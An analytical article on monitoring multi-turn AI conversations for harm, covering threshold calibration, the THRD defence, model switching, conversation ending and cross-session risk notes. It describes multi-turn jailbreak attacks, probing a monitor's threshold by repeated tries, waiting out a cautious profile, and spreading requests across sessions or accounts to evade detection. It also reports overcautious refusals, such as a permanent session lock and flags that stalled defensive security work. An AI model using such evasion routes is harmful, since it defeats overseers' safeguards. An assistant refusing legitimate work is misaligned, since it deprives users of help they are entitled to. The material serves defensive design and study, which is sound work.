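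The paper's table gives a recall of 0.900 at a threshold of 0.476 and 1.000 at 0.492. These can't both be right, because raising the threshold on a fixed set of scores can only lower recall or leave it unchanged. The column is labeled as recall on the test set, but 0.900 is the target that the researchers set on validation data, so the table probably repeats the target where it should give a measurement. If the 1.000 is correct, recall at 0.476 must also be 1.000.

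The 1.000 also needs checking. The validation and test sessions came from the same generator, so if a tenth of the harmful validation sessions scored below 0.476, about 20 of the roughly 200 harmful test sessions should have too. None did, possibly because many scores were tied or because the network used to set the first threshold differed from the one in the final test.

The result of zero false alarms is also too favourable, because the researchers set the threshold and measured the false positive rate on the same 1,000 chats. If a threshold sits at the highest of 1,000 scores, a new chat of the same kind has about a 1 in 1,001 chance of exceeding it. The researchers had also removed chats with unsafe keywords. That filter probably excluded many harmless chats by nurses, novelists and security trainers, which are the most likely to cause false alarms.

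A threshold set on artificial sessions can also be too high. In Mishra and colleagues' test on 750 human-written attacks and 222 ordinary chats, the standard version of CRA-Net reached an AUROC of 0.919. But with a threshold set on the artificial validation data, it caught only 20.7% of the attacks and flagged 1.8% of the chats. The attacks mostly scored above the chats, but most fell below the threshold because it was suited to artificial attacks.

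The 1.8% is surprising because a threshold set the same way for this version flagged 80% of the larger set of ordinary chats. Session length may partly explain the difference. The 222 chats all had three user messages, while those in the larger set had two to 16, which gave the score more chances to cross the threshold. The two tests may also have used different thresholds or training runs.

### A baseline that changes from the first turn

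Some detectors avoid a fixed threshold by comparing later turns with the opening of the same session. This works only if harmless sessions stay roughly level. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) describes a case in which they didn't, but it measured accuracy on arithmetic and record-keeping tasks, so it is indirect evidence about safety monitoring.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B had to keep track of records such as budgets and warehouse stock in 100-turn dialogues. Each turn included some changes and a question with an exact answer. Accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20.

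Accuracy also collapsed in the dialogues whose questions never became harder, which Şenol had intended as the normal baseline for setting the detectors' thresholds. With most settings, no accuracy threshold could keep false alarms in these dialogues to 5%. Accuracy declined from the first turn, so there was no stable period to compare with. When each request carried a correct summary of the records instead of the conversation history, accuracy on the easy dialogues stayed between 82% and 86% after turn 20.

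A deployed system usually can't measure accuracy directly, so Şenol also tried signals such as the consistency and coherence of the replies. None gave a reliable early warning. GPT-4o-mini's repeated answers became more similar in wording as its accuracy fell, so a monitor based on how erratic the replies were would have shown an improvement.

Şenol also calculates how much repeated checks reduce a detector's sensitivity. Suppose a detector tracks average accuracy over 20 turns, which is normally 80%, and the operator accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. With a single check, the detector can detect a drop of 24 percentage points four times out of five. If it checks at 67 successive turns and the total chance of a false alarm must stay at 5%, the drop has to be 38 points to be detected as often.

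Risk scores could have the same baseline problem. For example, the distance from the opening topic tends to grow in harmless sessions as users change the subject. By turn 40, a harmless session may look abnormal compared with its own opening, even if it is typical of harmless sessions at that turn. Comparing it with other harmless sessions at turn 40 is safer, but requires records of many that lasted that long.

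### Calibrating on real traffic

An operator can set and maintain the threshold in five steps.

1. **Decide how many false alarms are acceptable.** The costs of the action give one limit, and the capacity for review gives another. If a service has 100,000 sessions a day and its staff can read 200 flags, the monitor can flag at most 0.2% of sessions for review.

2. **Collect recent sessions from the service itself.** A random sample of real traffic is almost entirely harmless, but people should still read the sessions with the highest scores and remove any harmful ones. If one session in 1,000 is harmful and the target false positive rate is also 0.1%, harmful sessions could fill the whole top of the ranking. The threshold would then end up above them.

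3. **Set separate thresholds by turn and by use.** At turn 5, the monitor doesn't know how long the session will last, so it can't apply a threshold for 50-turn sessions. The operator can instead set one threshold for turns 1 to 10, another for turns 11 to 30 and a third for later turns. Each one limits the share of harmless sessions that the monitor flags for the first time in that stretch. Uses also differ. *Who's in Charge?* found a moderate or severe potential to undermine users' judgement or independence in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but very little in software development, which made up about 40% of use. Xie adds the user population and the sources from which the system retrieves information to the list of things that calibration may need to take into account.

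4. **Check the thresholds on new sessions.** If the monitor raises no alarm in $n$ harmless sessions, the 95% upper limit on its false positive rate is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$. This is 22% for 12 sessions, 1% for 300 and 0.1% for 3,000, so the operator should merge groups that are too small to check. The operator should then measure recall at the same thresholds on harmful sessions written by people. It also helps to read some sessions just below the threshold. Ash's judge examines each conversation four times, and the audit by Stamatis and colleagues originally followed up any conversation flagged at least once. In 318 conversations with only one or two flags, they found no case in which Ash had failed to offer crisis resources to a user at risk. For the next batch of conversations they required three flags.

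5. **Recalibrate after each model change.** A new assistant model can write longer replies or refuse in different words, and both can shift the scores even if users behave exactly as before. The same applies to changes in the monitor's own model and in the operator's instructions. Xie recommends suspending old guarantees after such a change and rebuilding them for the new conditions. The operator can first run the monitor on the new model's conversations without letting it act, and set new thresholds from the results.

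Between model changes, the operator should watch the share of sessions that the monitor flags. In Şenol's simulations, accuracy in a single dialogue had to fall by about 50 percentage points for a detector to reliably detect the change within 33 turns, but a fall of 10 points was enough when 18 dialogues were pooled. If a service normally flags 100 sessions a day, that number would typically vary by about ten either way, so a rise to 150 is unlikely to be chance. The rise could come from new users, an unannounced change to the assistant or more real harm, so someone needs to read a sample of the new flags before moving the threshold.

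## Changing the assistant's safety profile partway through

Mishra and colleagues suggest that once the session score crosses the threshold, the system respond with a warning, added friction, an audit log entry or a stricter policy. They also note that production systems often repeat policy reminders, prune the conversation's memory or end the session after repeated violations. The table lists the main options, from mild to severe.

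| Response | Effect on a harmful user | Effect on a user flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Ask what the answer is for | Has to invent a reason, which later messages may contradict | Answers one question and carries on |
| Add a reminder to the assistant's instructions | Meets more resistance but may still talk the assistant round | May notice only a more careful tone |
| Answer only in general terms | Loses the usable detail | Gets too little if the work needs that detail |
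| Withdraw tools or data access | Can't reach the files or services, however clever the wording | Can't finish tasks that depend on them |
| Switch to another model | Gets less capable or more careful help | Gets a different tone or a worse answer |
| Send to human review | Faces a better judge, perhaps after the reply has gone out | Loses some privacy and may have to wait |
| End the session | Loses the conversation so far but can usually start another | Loses the work so far |

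When a request is ambiguous, it helps to ask the user's purpose. The office assistant could ask why the user needs to know when a colleague leaves. Someone arranging a lunch can easily explain that, and the assistant could offer to pass on an invitation instead of saying when the colleague leaves. But the answer shouldn't lower the monitor's score much, since anyone can claim to be arranging a lunch.

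A reminder barely affects a harmless user, but it may not help much. In the small pilot by Liu and colleagues, repeated grounding did no better than a single instruction at the start. Withdrawing access is more dependable because it doesn't rely on the assistant's judgement. Without the staff directory, the office assistant can't look up the leaving time even if the user has completely fooled it. But anything it has already looked up remains in the conversation.

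Human review works only if a reviewer is available. An operator can hold the reply until a reviewer has read the session, but this makes harmless users wait. The operator can instead send the reply and have the session reviewed afterwards, which may be too late to prevent harm.

The right response also depends on the kind of risk. The job applicant who sees no point in applying anywhere needs a better reply, which withdrawing tools or ending the session would not provide. For deliberate misuse, the more severe responses further down the table need stronger evidence, so an operator would normally set a separate threshold for each.

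### How THRD scores a turn

*THRD* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines a running score with three levels of response, the last of which is permanent. It uses existing language models instead of training a new one, with separate prompts to score the user's latest message from 1 to 5, label the conversation so far as safe or unsafe, and judge whether the assistant's reply may help someone do harm.

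The score at turn $i$ is

$$F_i = R_i + \left(1 - \frac{R_i - 1}{4}\right)\sqrt{\alpha H^2 + \beta P^2}$$

Here $R_i$ is the score of the latest message. $H$ equals a constant $\gamma$ if the history check at the previous turn returned "unsafe", and 0 otherwise. $P$ equals $\gamma$ if the previous reply might help someone do harm, and 0 otherwise. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each signal counts. The factor in front of the square root falls from 1 to 0 as $R_i$ rises from 1 to 5, so the history matters most when the latest message looks harmless.

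If the score has not fallen over the last three turns, THRD adds a penalty $\delta$. The assistant answers normally up to a score of 2.0, answers under safety constraints up to 3.5, and refuses above that. After one refusal, the assistant refuses all later messages in the conversation without evaluating them.

The following example uses invented values of 2 for $\gamma$ and 0.5 for $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\delta$.

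| Turn | Message score | Warning from the previous turn | Score before penalty | Final score | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | None | 2.00 | 2.00 | Normal answer |
| 2 | 3 | None | 3.00 | 3.00 | Constrained answer |
| 3 | 2 | The reply may help someone do harm | 3.06 | 3.56 | Refusal |

The third message triggers the lock even though it looks milder than the second. The warning about the previous reply keeps the score from falling, and the penalty then raises the score above 3.5.

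Ma and colleagues describe the penalty as a response to rising scores, but their condition also holds when scores stay level. A novelist whose messages all score 3 would therefore get the penalty at the third turn, and any $\delta$ above 0.5 would lock the session. The reply check could also cause trouble because it runs only after the user has received the reply. Ma and colleagues reason that one partly helpful reply rarely completes an attack, but this is less convincing for personal data, where a single answer can do the harm.

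### What THRD achieved

Ma and colleagues tested THRD on two small models from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, against two automated attacks. In X-Teaming, several models plan and revise the attack together, while Tempest explores many branches of a conversation at once. The researchers compared THRD with PROACT and SAGE, two defences designed for single messages, which they ran separately on each turn. The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, with GPT-4o as the judge.

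| Model and attack | No defence | PROACT | SAGE | THRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, X-Teaming | 100% | 63.5% | 86.2% | 4.0% |
| Qwen, Tempest | 84.3% | 2.6% | 4.9% | 2.1% |
| Llama, X-Teaming | 86.7% | 47.4% | 17.5% | 1.6% |
| Llama, Tempest | 84.7% | 2.4% | 6.7% | 0.6% |

On a second set of requests, THRD let through 0.5% to 1.3% of attacks on Qwen and 0.2% to 1.0% of attacks on Llama. Across both sets, the range was 0.2% to 4.0%. The models' scores on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic fell by no more than 1.5 percentage points.

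The Tempest attack hardly tests how well a defence uses conversation history, since defences without memory stopped nearly all Tempest attempts. The X-Teaming attack is more informative, and Ma and colleagues also used it to test THRD on Llama with parts of the defence removed one at a time.

| Version | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Full system | 1.6% |
| Without the permanent lock | 5.2% |
| Without the reply check | 17.1% |
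| Without the message score | 25.4% |
| Without the history check | 26.1% |
| Without the history and reply checks | 33.3% |

Without the lock, THRD still cut attack success from 86.7% to 5.2%, so the scoring accounts for most of the reduction. Adding the lock stopped about two thirds of the attacks that still succeeded.

Ma and colleagues also recorded when THRD first refused. On Qwen, this happened at the first turn in 18.0% of X-Teaming attacks, at the second in 55.8% and later in 26.2%. On Llama, the figures were 29.1%, 61.8% and 9.1%. Over 70% of the attacks on each model therefore got past the first turn. A filter without memory also checks the second message, so these figures alone don't prove Ma and colleagues' claim that a defence has to combine information across turns. The jump from 1.6% to 33.3% without the history and reply checks is better evidence.

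Other results in the paper are weaker. Shuffling the order of earlier turns raised Tempest's success rate from 0.7% to 1.3% on Qwen and from 0.8% to 1.2% on Llama, and Ma and colleagues take this as confirmation that order matters. But without shuffling, the rate also varied between experiments on the same requests, from 0.5% to 0.7% on Qwen and from 0.8% to 1.0% on Llama. All seven versions of the scoring formula they compared kept the rate below 2%, so a designer could probably use a plain weighted sum instead of the square root.

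Ma and colleagues also stress that under 3% of attack conversations ended with a score below the threshold, even when they set it at 1.0. That figure is uninformative because 1 is the lowest score the formula can give, and a lower threshold makes attacks easier to catch. The experiment's more useful result is the false alarm rate, which fell from nearly 100% at a threshold of 1.0 to under 20% at 2.0.

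Speed is a serious obstacle to using THRD. On one consumer graphics card, the three checks took about 15 seconds per turn for Qwen and 22 for Llama, with most of that time spent on the history. The attacks weren't designed to evade THRD, and Ma and colleagues expect that attacks aimed at its prompts or scoring could do better.

### For and against a permanent lock

The argument for locking is that an attacker who has been refused will try again, and a lock makes further attempts in the same session useless. Attack success on Llama fell when Ma and colleagues added a lock.

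Ma and colleagues' test of false alarms can't show how often the lock would wrongly refuse later messages after a mistake, because each test question is a separate conversation. They note that the lock doesn't affect this measurement. The test uses XSTest, a collection of safe questions that sound unsafe. With THRD, the rate of mistaken refusals rose from 9.6% to 12.4% on Qwen and from 16.0% to 18.8% on Llama. The Qwen figure comes from the best of several versions of the message-scoring prompt.

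The harm from mistaken refusals can be large in a long session. Suppose a harmless user plans to send a certain number of messages, and each has an independent 1% chance (an invented rate) of being refused by mistake.

| Planned length | Replies lost without a lock | Replies lost with a lock |
|---|---|---|
| 10 turns | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 30 turns | 0.3 | 4.2 |
| 100 turns | 1.0 | 37.2 |

These are averages, and with the lock, most of the loss falls on users whose false alarm comes early, because they lose everything after it. Real false alarms cluster in the same sessions, so the gap would be smaller than this, but nobody has measured it for THRD. Measuring it would require running long, harmless conversations on awkward subjects with and without the lock.

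A lock also stops an attacker only until they open a new conversation, unless the operator carries the flag over. An automated attacker can start again in a few seconds, but a harmless user locked out after fifty turns of work has to explain everything again. An assistant that suddenly refuses every message could also endanger someone in crisis.

Ma and colleagues concede that the lock may be too conservative for general-purpose systems and suggest that future versions allow recovery. The lock makes more sense where a single successful attack could be catastrophic and users have another way to get legitimate work done. Most operators would do better to lock fewer functions. For example, if questions about a colleague's movements raise an alarm, the office assistant could lose access to the staff directory for the rest of the session but still help with spreadsheets.

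### Separate values for entering and leaving caution

A reversible system needs a rule for returning to normal. With a single threshold of 2.5, a session whose score moves between 2.4 and 2.6 would switch profiles at almost every turn. The usual solution is hysteresis, which sets a lower threshold for leaving the stricter profile than for entering it.

Suppose the assistant becomes cautious when the score reaches 2.5 and returns to normal after three consecutive turns below 1.0. (These values wouldn't work with THRD's formula, which never gives a score below 1.) The table applies this rule to the CUSUM score of the earlier seven-turn example, followed by harmless turns that each score 0.05.

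| Turn | Turn score | Session score | Profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.35 | 1.65 | Normal |
| 6 | 0.40 | 2.74 | Cautious |
| 7 | 0.45 | 4.04 | Cautious |
| 8 | 0.05 | 2.60 | Cautious |
| 9 | 0.05 | 1.15 | Cautious |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0 | Cautious |
| 11 | 0.05 | 0 | Cautious |
| 12 | 0.05 | 0 | Normal from the next turn |

With the single threshold, caution would have ended at turn 9. The second value and the three-turn rule extend it to turn 12, and a harmless user gets the normal assistant back without doing anything.

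A harmful user can also regain the less cautious profile by sending five messages about recipes, which bring the session score down to zero. If the user then returns to messages that score 0.45 each, the first raises the session score to 1.30, and caution returns only after the second raises it to 2.60.

The operator can make users wait longer before the session leaves the cautious profile. If a harmless turn can subtract at most 0.3, the same user needs 13 harmless turns instead of five. The operator could also require six quiet turns after a second alarm and keep the session cautious after a third. Lowering the entry value to 1.2 once a session has raised an alarm would catch the returning user at the first turn scoring 0.45, but it would also catch a harmless user who asks one odd question after a false alarm. None of these changes stops a patient person, so information or tools whose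 misuse would be serious shouldn't come back automatically.

If the session score depends on the assistant's replies, the assistant can also cycle between its cautious and normal profiles. A cautious assistant gives away less, so its replies score lower even if the user keeps asking for the same thing. The session score then falls, the assistant returns to its normal profile, and its replies score higher again. The score used to decide when to end the cautious profile should therefore depend mainly on what the user asks for.

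When a cautious profile ends, the assistant stops refusing, and a monitor that tracks the refusal trend could mistake this for a user wearing the assistant down. The operator should record the profile in force at each turn so that the monitor can ignore shifts in refusals caused by a profile change.

### Switching models at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic both switch models during conversations, but for different reasons. According to The Decoder, OpenAI planned in September 2025 to send conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which take longer to answer and which the company considers more consistent on safety. This switch is meant to give the user better help, while a switch to a less capable model is meant to limit what a dangerous user can get.

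The system had a wider scope when OpenAI began testing it later that month. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that the system could switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". The switch was temporary and applied to one message at a time. Heise's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* pointed out that OpenAI didn't disclose how sensitive a topic had to be to trigger a switch.

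OpenAI has since changed which model receives these conversations. In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) described sending them to GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, when the user had selected a non-reasoning model or the automatic setting. In December, Gizmodo reported that OpenAI no longer sent sensitive queries to its reasoning model, partly because GPT-5.2 Instant handled them better. It is unclear from these accounts whether ChatGPT still switches models in response to distress as of late 2026.

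OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards switch in the other direction. Early in 2026, OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* described classifiers that checked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, a model less capable at hacking. The checks first applied to whole accounts, but OpenAI planned to apply most of them to individual requests instead. By late 2026, OpenAI's help page on its access programme for security work said that a safety message can mean the system has blocked, slowed or rerouted a request. A user may see a message that access is "temporarily limited", but the page doesn't say how long the limit lasts or what score triggers it.

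Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists three kinds of request that trigger a switch: offensive hacking techniques, much of the biology that could serve both medicine and weapons, and some work on building advanced AI models. When a classifier flags such a request, an Opus model answers it instead of Fable 5, currently Opus 5 for biology and Opus 4.8 for hacking. The less capable Opus model then stays in place for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back.

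According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5 and 5.5 fall back to Opus 4.8 for higher-risk hacking requests, and Opus 5.5 also falls back to Opus 5 for sensitive biology. The system blocks attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning and doesn't switch to another model for them.

These classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and memory, so a user can trigger a switch without typing anything suspicious. If the user switches back while the flagged request is still in the conversation, the system may switch again. Editing the request often prevents this, which lets harmless users get back to work quickly but also lets an attacker remove the evidence and try other wording.

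Developers who use Claude through the API have to turn fallback on. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, once a request has fallen back to the substitute model, later requests in the same conversation go straight to that model for about an hour. Anthropic doesn't guarantee this, so applications have to handle cases where the original model answers again sooner. Developers who want a firm rule for when to return to the original model have to build it themselves.

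None of these descriptions mentions a running session score. Anthropic's system can react to earlier turns because its classifiers still read them, and the user decides when to go back. OpenAI's emotional routing made a new decision for each message, which avoids holding users to an earlier decision but could change the assistant's tone twice in three replies.

### Assistants that end the conversation

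In August 2025, Anthropic gave two Claude models the ability to end conversations in its consumer chat products. They may do so only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect an abusive or harmful conversation have failed, or when the user asks (Anthropic, *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset*, 2025). Anthropic introduced the feature mainly in case AI systems have interests that abusive conversations could harm, and secondarily to protect people.

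Claude ends a conversation based on its own judgement, and Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts at redirection must fail first. The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* describes a reporter's failed attempt to provoke Claude into ending a chat. One attempt can't show how often the feature works, but the result fits Anthropic's description of the feature as a rare measure.

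Once Claude has ended a conversation, the user can't send new messages in it, but they can immediately start another or edit an earlier message to continue in a new branch. Because users can keep their long conversations this way, the measure is much gentler than THRD's lock, but it is also a weak barrier to a determined attacker. Anthropic also tells Claude not to end a conversation when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. An operator who adds automatic termination to a session monitor should make the same exception.

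### What to tell the user

Both companies have received complaints about silent changes. OpenAI didn't announce its emotional routing inside the chat, and The Decoder reported that a switch became obvious only if users asked ChatGPT which model was answering. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* describes paying customers who accused the company of secretly giving them inferior models. One forum user, in *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, objected that subscribers couldn't keep a chat on the model they were paying for. These complaints don't show how many conversations the system switched or whether it was wrong to do so.

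According to Tech Jack Solutions, which draws on press reports, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a safeguard that silently weakened its answers to some developers' queries. By 11 June, Anthropic had called this the wrong trade-off and replaced the safeguard with a visible switch to Opus 4.8. The classifier's threshold reportedly stayed the same, so the company decided it could reveal the switch without loosening the filter.

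The security argument for not notifying users is that each notice gives attackers information. Suppose a user can adjust how suspicious a message looks on a scale from 0 to 1, and the monitor announces each alarm. The user can try 0.5, then 0.25 or 0.75, and keep halving the range. Ten tries locate the threshold to within about 0.001. Real users have much less control over their scores, and a running score that changes with every message is harder to probe, but repeated testing still gives useful information.

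Not telling users about the change doesn't prevent this kind of probing, however. An attacker can send the same question in a fresh conversation and compare the answers. A harmless user, who has no reason to suspect a change, may rely on a weaker answer or conclude that the product is broken. In August 2026, users in *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* complained that a smaller model was answering under the name of the one they had selected, and OpenAI replied that it was looking into it. Nothing shows that the reported switch was a safety measure. Without reliable labels, though, users can't tell whether a model was switched for safety, to save money, or by mistake.

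A good notice would say that the assistant has changed, roughly why, what it can no longer do and how to continue. It should leave out the score, the threshold and the exact phrase that triggered the change. Anthropic's current practice comes close. Its apps announce the switch and label the reply with the model that wrote it, and developers receive the broad category of the refusal, such as "cyber" or "bio", if there is one.

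Anthropic also makes probing cost money by charging for blocked requests in biology, AI development and the extraction of hidden reasoning, even if the model produced nothing. The company says this is to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests blocked before any output, because it charges only in the categories with the fewest false positives. This limit is sensible because people would otherwise pay for the classifier's mistakes.

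The wording should also avoid accusing anyone. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* states that a notice doesn't by itself mean the user has broken the rules, but a carelessly worded one can sound like an accusation. Vaughan's personal blog post *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (2026) describes security engineers who saw a banner about "multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk" while doing defensive work, such as assessing a known vulnerability. The assistant then responded more slowly and in the worst cases stopped working on their goals. A person in distress might take a notice about flags as a rejection, so the assistant could instead explain that it wants to be careful and offer support.

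Both companies let users contest a mistake. OpenAI takes feedback on single replies. If it repeatedly blocks someone's legitimate requests, it asks them to contact support with the details. Anthropic has a feedback button and separate verification programmes for security work and life sciences. Verification can reduce later interruptions, but it requires effort that an occasional user won't make. OpenAI's programme for individuals, for example, requires a paid plan and a physical security key.

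These routes also take too long for someone in the middle of a session. A nurse on a night shift who gets a vague answer about an overdose can't wait for somebody to read a form next week. The notice should offer something that works immediately, such as a button that asks a second, more accurate classifier to recheck the session, or a way to unlock moderately sensitive detail by stating a professional purpose. Neither would be safe for the most dangerous subjects, where the user would have to wait for a person to decide.

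## Carrying risk information between sessions

If a score starts at zero in every conversation, a user can easily evade it by spreading questions over several conversations. Suppose the user of the office assistant learns a colleague's team, office, working days and leaving time in four separate conversations, one fact in each. The disclosure index never rises above 0.044, but it reaches 0.556 if the user learns the same four facts in one conversation.

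Warning signs of distress can disappear in the same way, even when no one is trying to hide them. The job applicant who saw no point in applying anywhere might start a new chat the next day and ask how to write a simple will. Most people who ask about wills have ordinary reasons, and the remark that makes this request worrying is in the previous day's conversation.

### What an operator can keep

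| Record | What it adds to the next session | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A number | A higher starting score | Gives no reason, so nobody can check it |
| A short note | Facts that change the meaning of a later request | Passes on any mistake its writer made |
| The full transcript | Everything, including evidence against a false alarm | Holds the most private data and takes longest to read |
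| A flag on the account | A reason for review, limits or a ban | Applies to an account, which may not match one person |

Carrying over a number is the simplest option. Suppose a session ends with a fading sum of 1.30, the next session starts at half of that, and the alarm value is 1.0. If every new turn scores 0.45, the alarm triggers at the second turn instead of the third. But ten harmless turns would erase most of the carried score, so it should fade by the day rather than by the turn. The number also doesn't record whether the user was in despair or tracking a colleague.

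A list of what the user has obtained is more informative. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) compares three ways of judging a user's history. The first judges each session alone. The second gives a language model the 20 messages across all sessions that most resemble descriptions of known attacks. In the third, called Magnet, a model checks the assistant's output in each session against an expert-written list of capabilities and marks the ones it finds. The user's record contains every capability marked in any session, so repeated or irrelevant sessions add nothing. Magnet flags the user when the record covers a chosen share of the components of any one attack.

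| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 44.6% | 96.2% |
| Selected messages | 72.0% | 94.5% |
| Magnet | 75.0% | about 95% |

Using the history clearly helped, but the results don't show which of the two methods that used it is better. The percentages are consistent with a test of 168 attacks and 168 other histories, in which Magnet caught only five more attacks than message selection. Magnet would also have flagged six of the other histories, or 3.6%. At that false-positive rate, if one user in 1,000 were malicious, only about 2% of Magnet's flags would be correct. The false-positive rate for ordinary users may be lower, because the other histories included failed attacks as well as real chats.

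Magnet's record also never shrinks. A web developer who builds a login page in March and automates a company's emails in June could slowly collect most of the components of an attack without planning one. Isak and Dressman found that adding harmless sessions to attacks made little difference to detection, but this result doesn't show how many harmless users would eventually reach the threshold.

Keeping a small selection of fragments from past sessions can work better than having a model read every transcript. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested a model that read the full log and one that judged each session alone. Both lost about half of their recall on a harder set of attacks, rewritten so that the danger showed only across sessions. A memory limited to the 50 most significant fragments held up on both sets. The full logs fitted within the model's input limit,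 so the model that read them must have missed evidence it had been given. The size of the effect is uncertain because each set had only 54 scenarios, all the judges were Claude models, and the author works for a security company.

### OpenAI's safety summaries

On 14 May 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT uses short notes of this kind, which it calls safety summaries. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them. They record facts from earlier conversations that may matter in rare, high-risk situations, and ChatGPT uses them only when relevant to a serious safety concern. The company distinguishes them from ChatGPT's ordinary memory, which personalises answers.

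The summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI may later explore similar methods for biology or cybersecurity. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to create a summary, how much earlier context to include and how long the model should use it. OpenAI keeps the summaries for a "limited time" but doesn't say how long that is, or whether deleting the original chat also deletes the summary.

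The company tested the May update on simulated high-risk conversations. The table shows the reported improvement in how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response.

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Across conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI gives no baselines for these gains and doesn't say whether they are relative or in percentage points. If ChatGPT had given the safe response in 30% of the cross-conversation tests on harm to others, a 52% gain would bring it to 46% if the gain is relative, or 82% if it is in percentage points.

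Whether the 52% gain is relative or in percentage points, ChatGPT had previously failed to give the intended response in at least a third of those tests. A relative gain of 52% requires a starting success rate of 66% or less, since the new rate can't exceed 100%, and a gain of 52 percentage points requires 48% or less. OpenAI chose difficult cases, so the failure rate in ordinary use could be much lower.

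The results also don't isolate the effect of the summaries, because the update included new training in recognising and using context. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have to run the newly trained model on the same cases with and without the summaries.

In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality. The factuality score matters more, because a false statement can still be highly relevant. An average of 4.34 could mean that about two thirds of the summaries scored 4 and the rest 5, or that 83.5% scored 5 and 16.5% scored 1. The share of seriously wrong summaries matters more than the average to people who get a wrong one.

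### When the note is wrong

A wrong note carried between sessions can affect many conversations. Suppose a user asks how to help a suicidal friend, and the summary of that conversation records that the user is suicidal. A week later, the user asks about the side effects of a parent's medicine and gets a guarded answer with a crisis line number. The assistant has no reason to doubt the note, and the user doesn't know why the assistant answered that way.

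OpenAI found that everyday answers were broadly comparable in quality with and without its summaries, and that users had no meaningful preference between them. This is reassuring about ordinary chats, but the comparison would barely detect harm to the few people whose summaries are wrong. A better test would put deliberate errors into summaries, ask harmless questions on related subjects, and measure how often the answers got worse.

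According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, turning off memory or personalisation doesn't disable safety features that use limited context in high-risk situations. This makes sense because a person planning violence could otherwise switch the safeguard off. But someone in distress may say less if they know the system will keep a note about it.

If flags never expired, many harmless people would eventually have one. If a person has 100 harmless sessions a year, each with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, flags that expire after 30 days would be active about 8% of the time. In practice, false alarms cluster around certain people, so some nurses and crime writers might still have a flag almost permanently.

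### Flags attached to accounts

An account flag can lead to a ban, not just a more cautious answer. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated systems that flag accounts or conversations, and trained staff who review what was flagged alongside the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time. If the staff find a serious violation, OpenAI may disable the account, ban the user's other accounts and try to prevent new ones. Users can appeal. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

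A case in Canada shows how a risk flag on an account can fail when the user opens a second one. In June 2025 OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar. Police say she killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. AP's *OpenAI says Canada mass shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered her second account only after police had released her name. A safety summary tied to the first account wouldn't have reached the second one either.

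OpenAI had considered telling the police about the first account but decided the activity didn't meet its threshold. It later said it would refer the same account under its revised rules. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) reports that the company tries to avoid over-enforcement partly because of privacy and the distress an unannounced police visit can cause. With a lower threshold, more harmless people would receive such visits.

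Risk notes saved from earlier sessions can cause problems when people share an account. If a father and his teenage daughter use the same one, a note about her despair could make the assistant treat his questions as signs of a crisis. A careless answer could also reveal to him what she had written. The assistant should therefore never quote a note or assume that the person typing is the one it describes.

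Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts by payment details, device fingerprints, login tokens or internet addresses. These are harder to change than an account name, but an office or household may share an internet address, so linking by address could apply one person's flag to everyone there. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* groups similar suspicious requests from different accounts without identifying the person behind them, though this method's advantage over ordinary monitoring narrows as harmless traffic grows.

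### Who stores the history

The company that supplies the model and the developer who builds an application with it see different parts of a user's activity. The developer of the office assistant sees only what happens in that application. A user who gets two facts there and two from another company's assistant leaves an incomplete record in both. The supplier may process all four requests without being able to tell that they came from the same person.

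Many business customers also don't want the supplier to keep any of their data. When Anthropic released its Mythos-class models in June 2026, it required 30 days of data retention, even for organisations that had arranged for none. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests, for example when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt. By default, no Anthropic employee could read the stored conversations, and a tamper-proof log recorded any access by approved reviewers.

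The requirement lasted less than three months. In *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, Willing (2026) reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models under it. Anthropic's replacement will keep the monitoring data in cloud storage that the customer controls and let the customer decide who reviews flagged activity. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026. Until then, eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 without retention.

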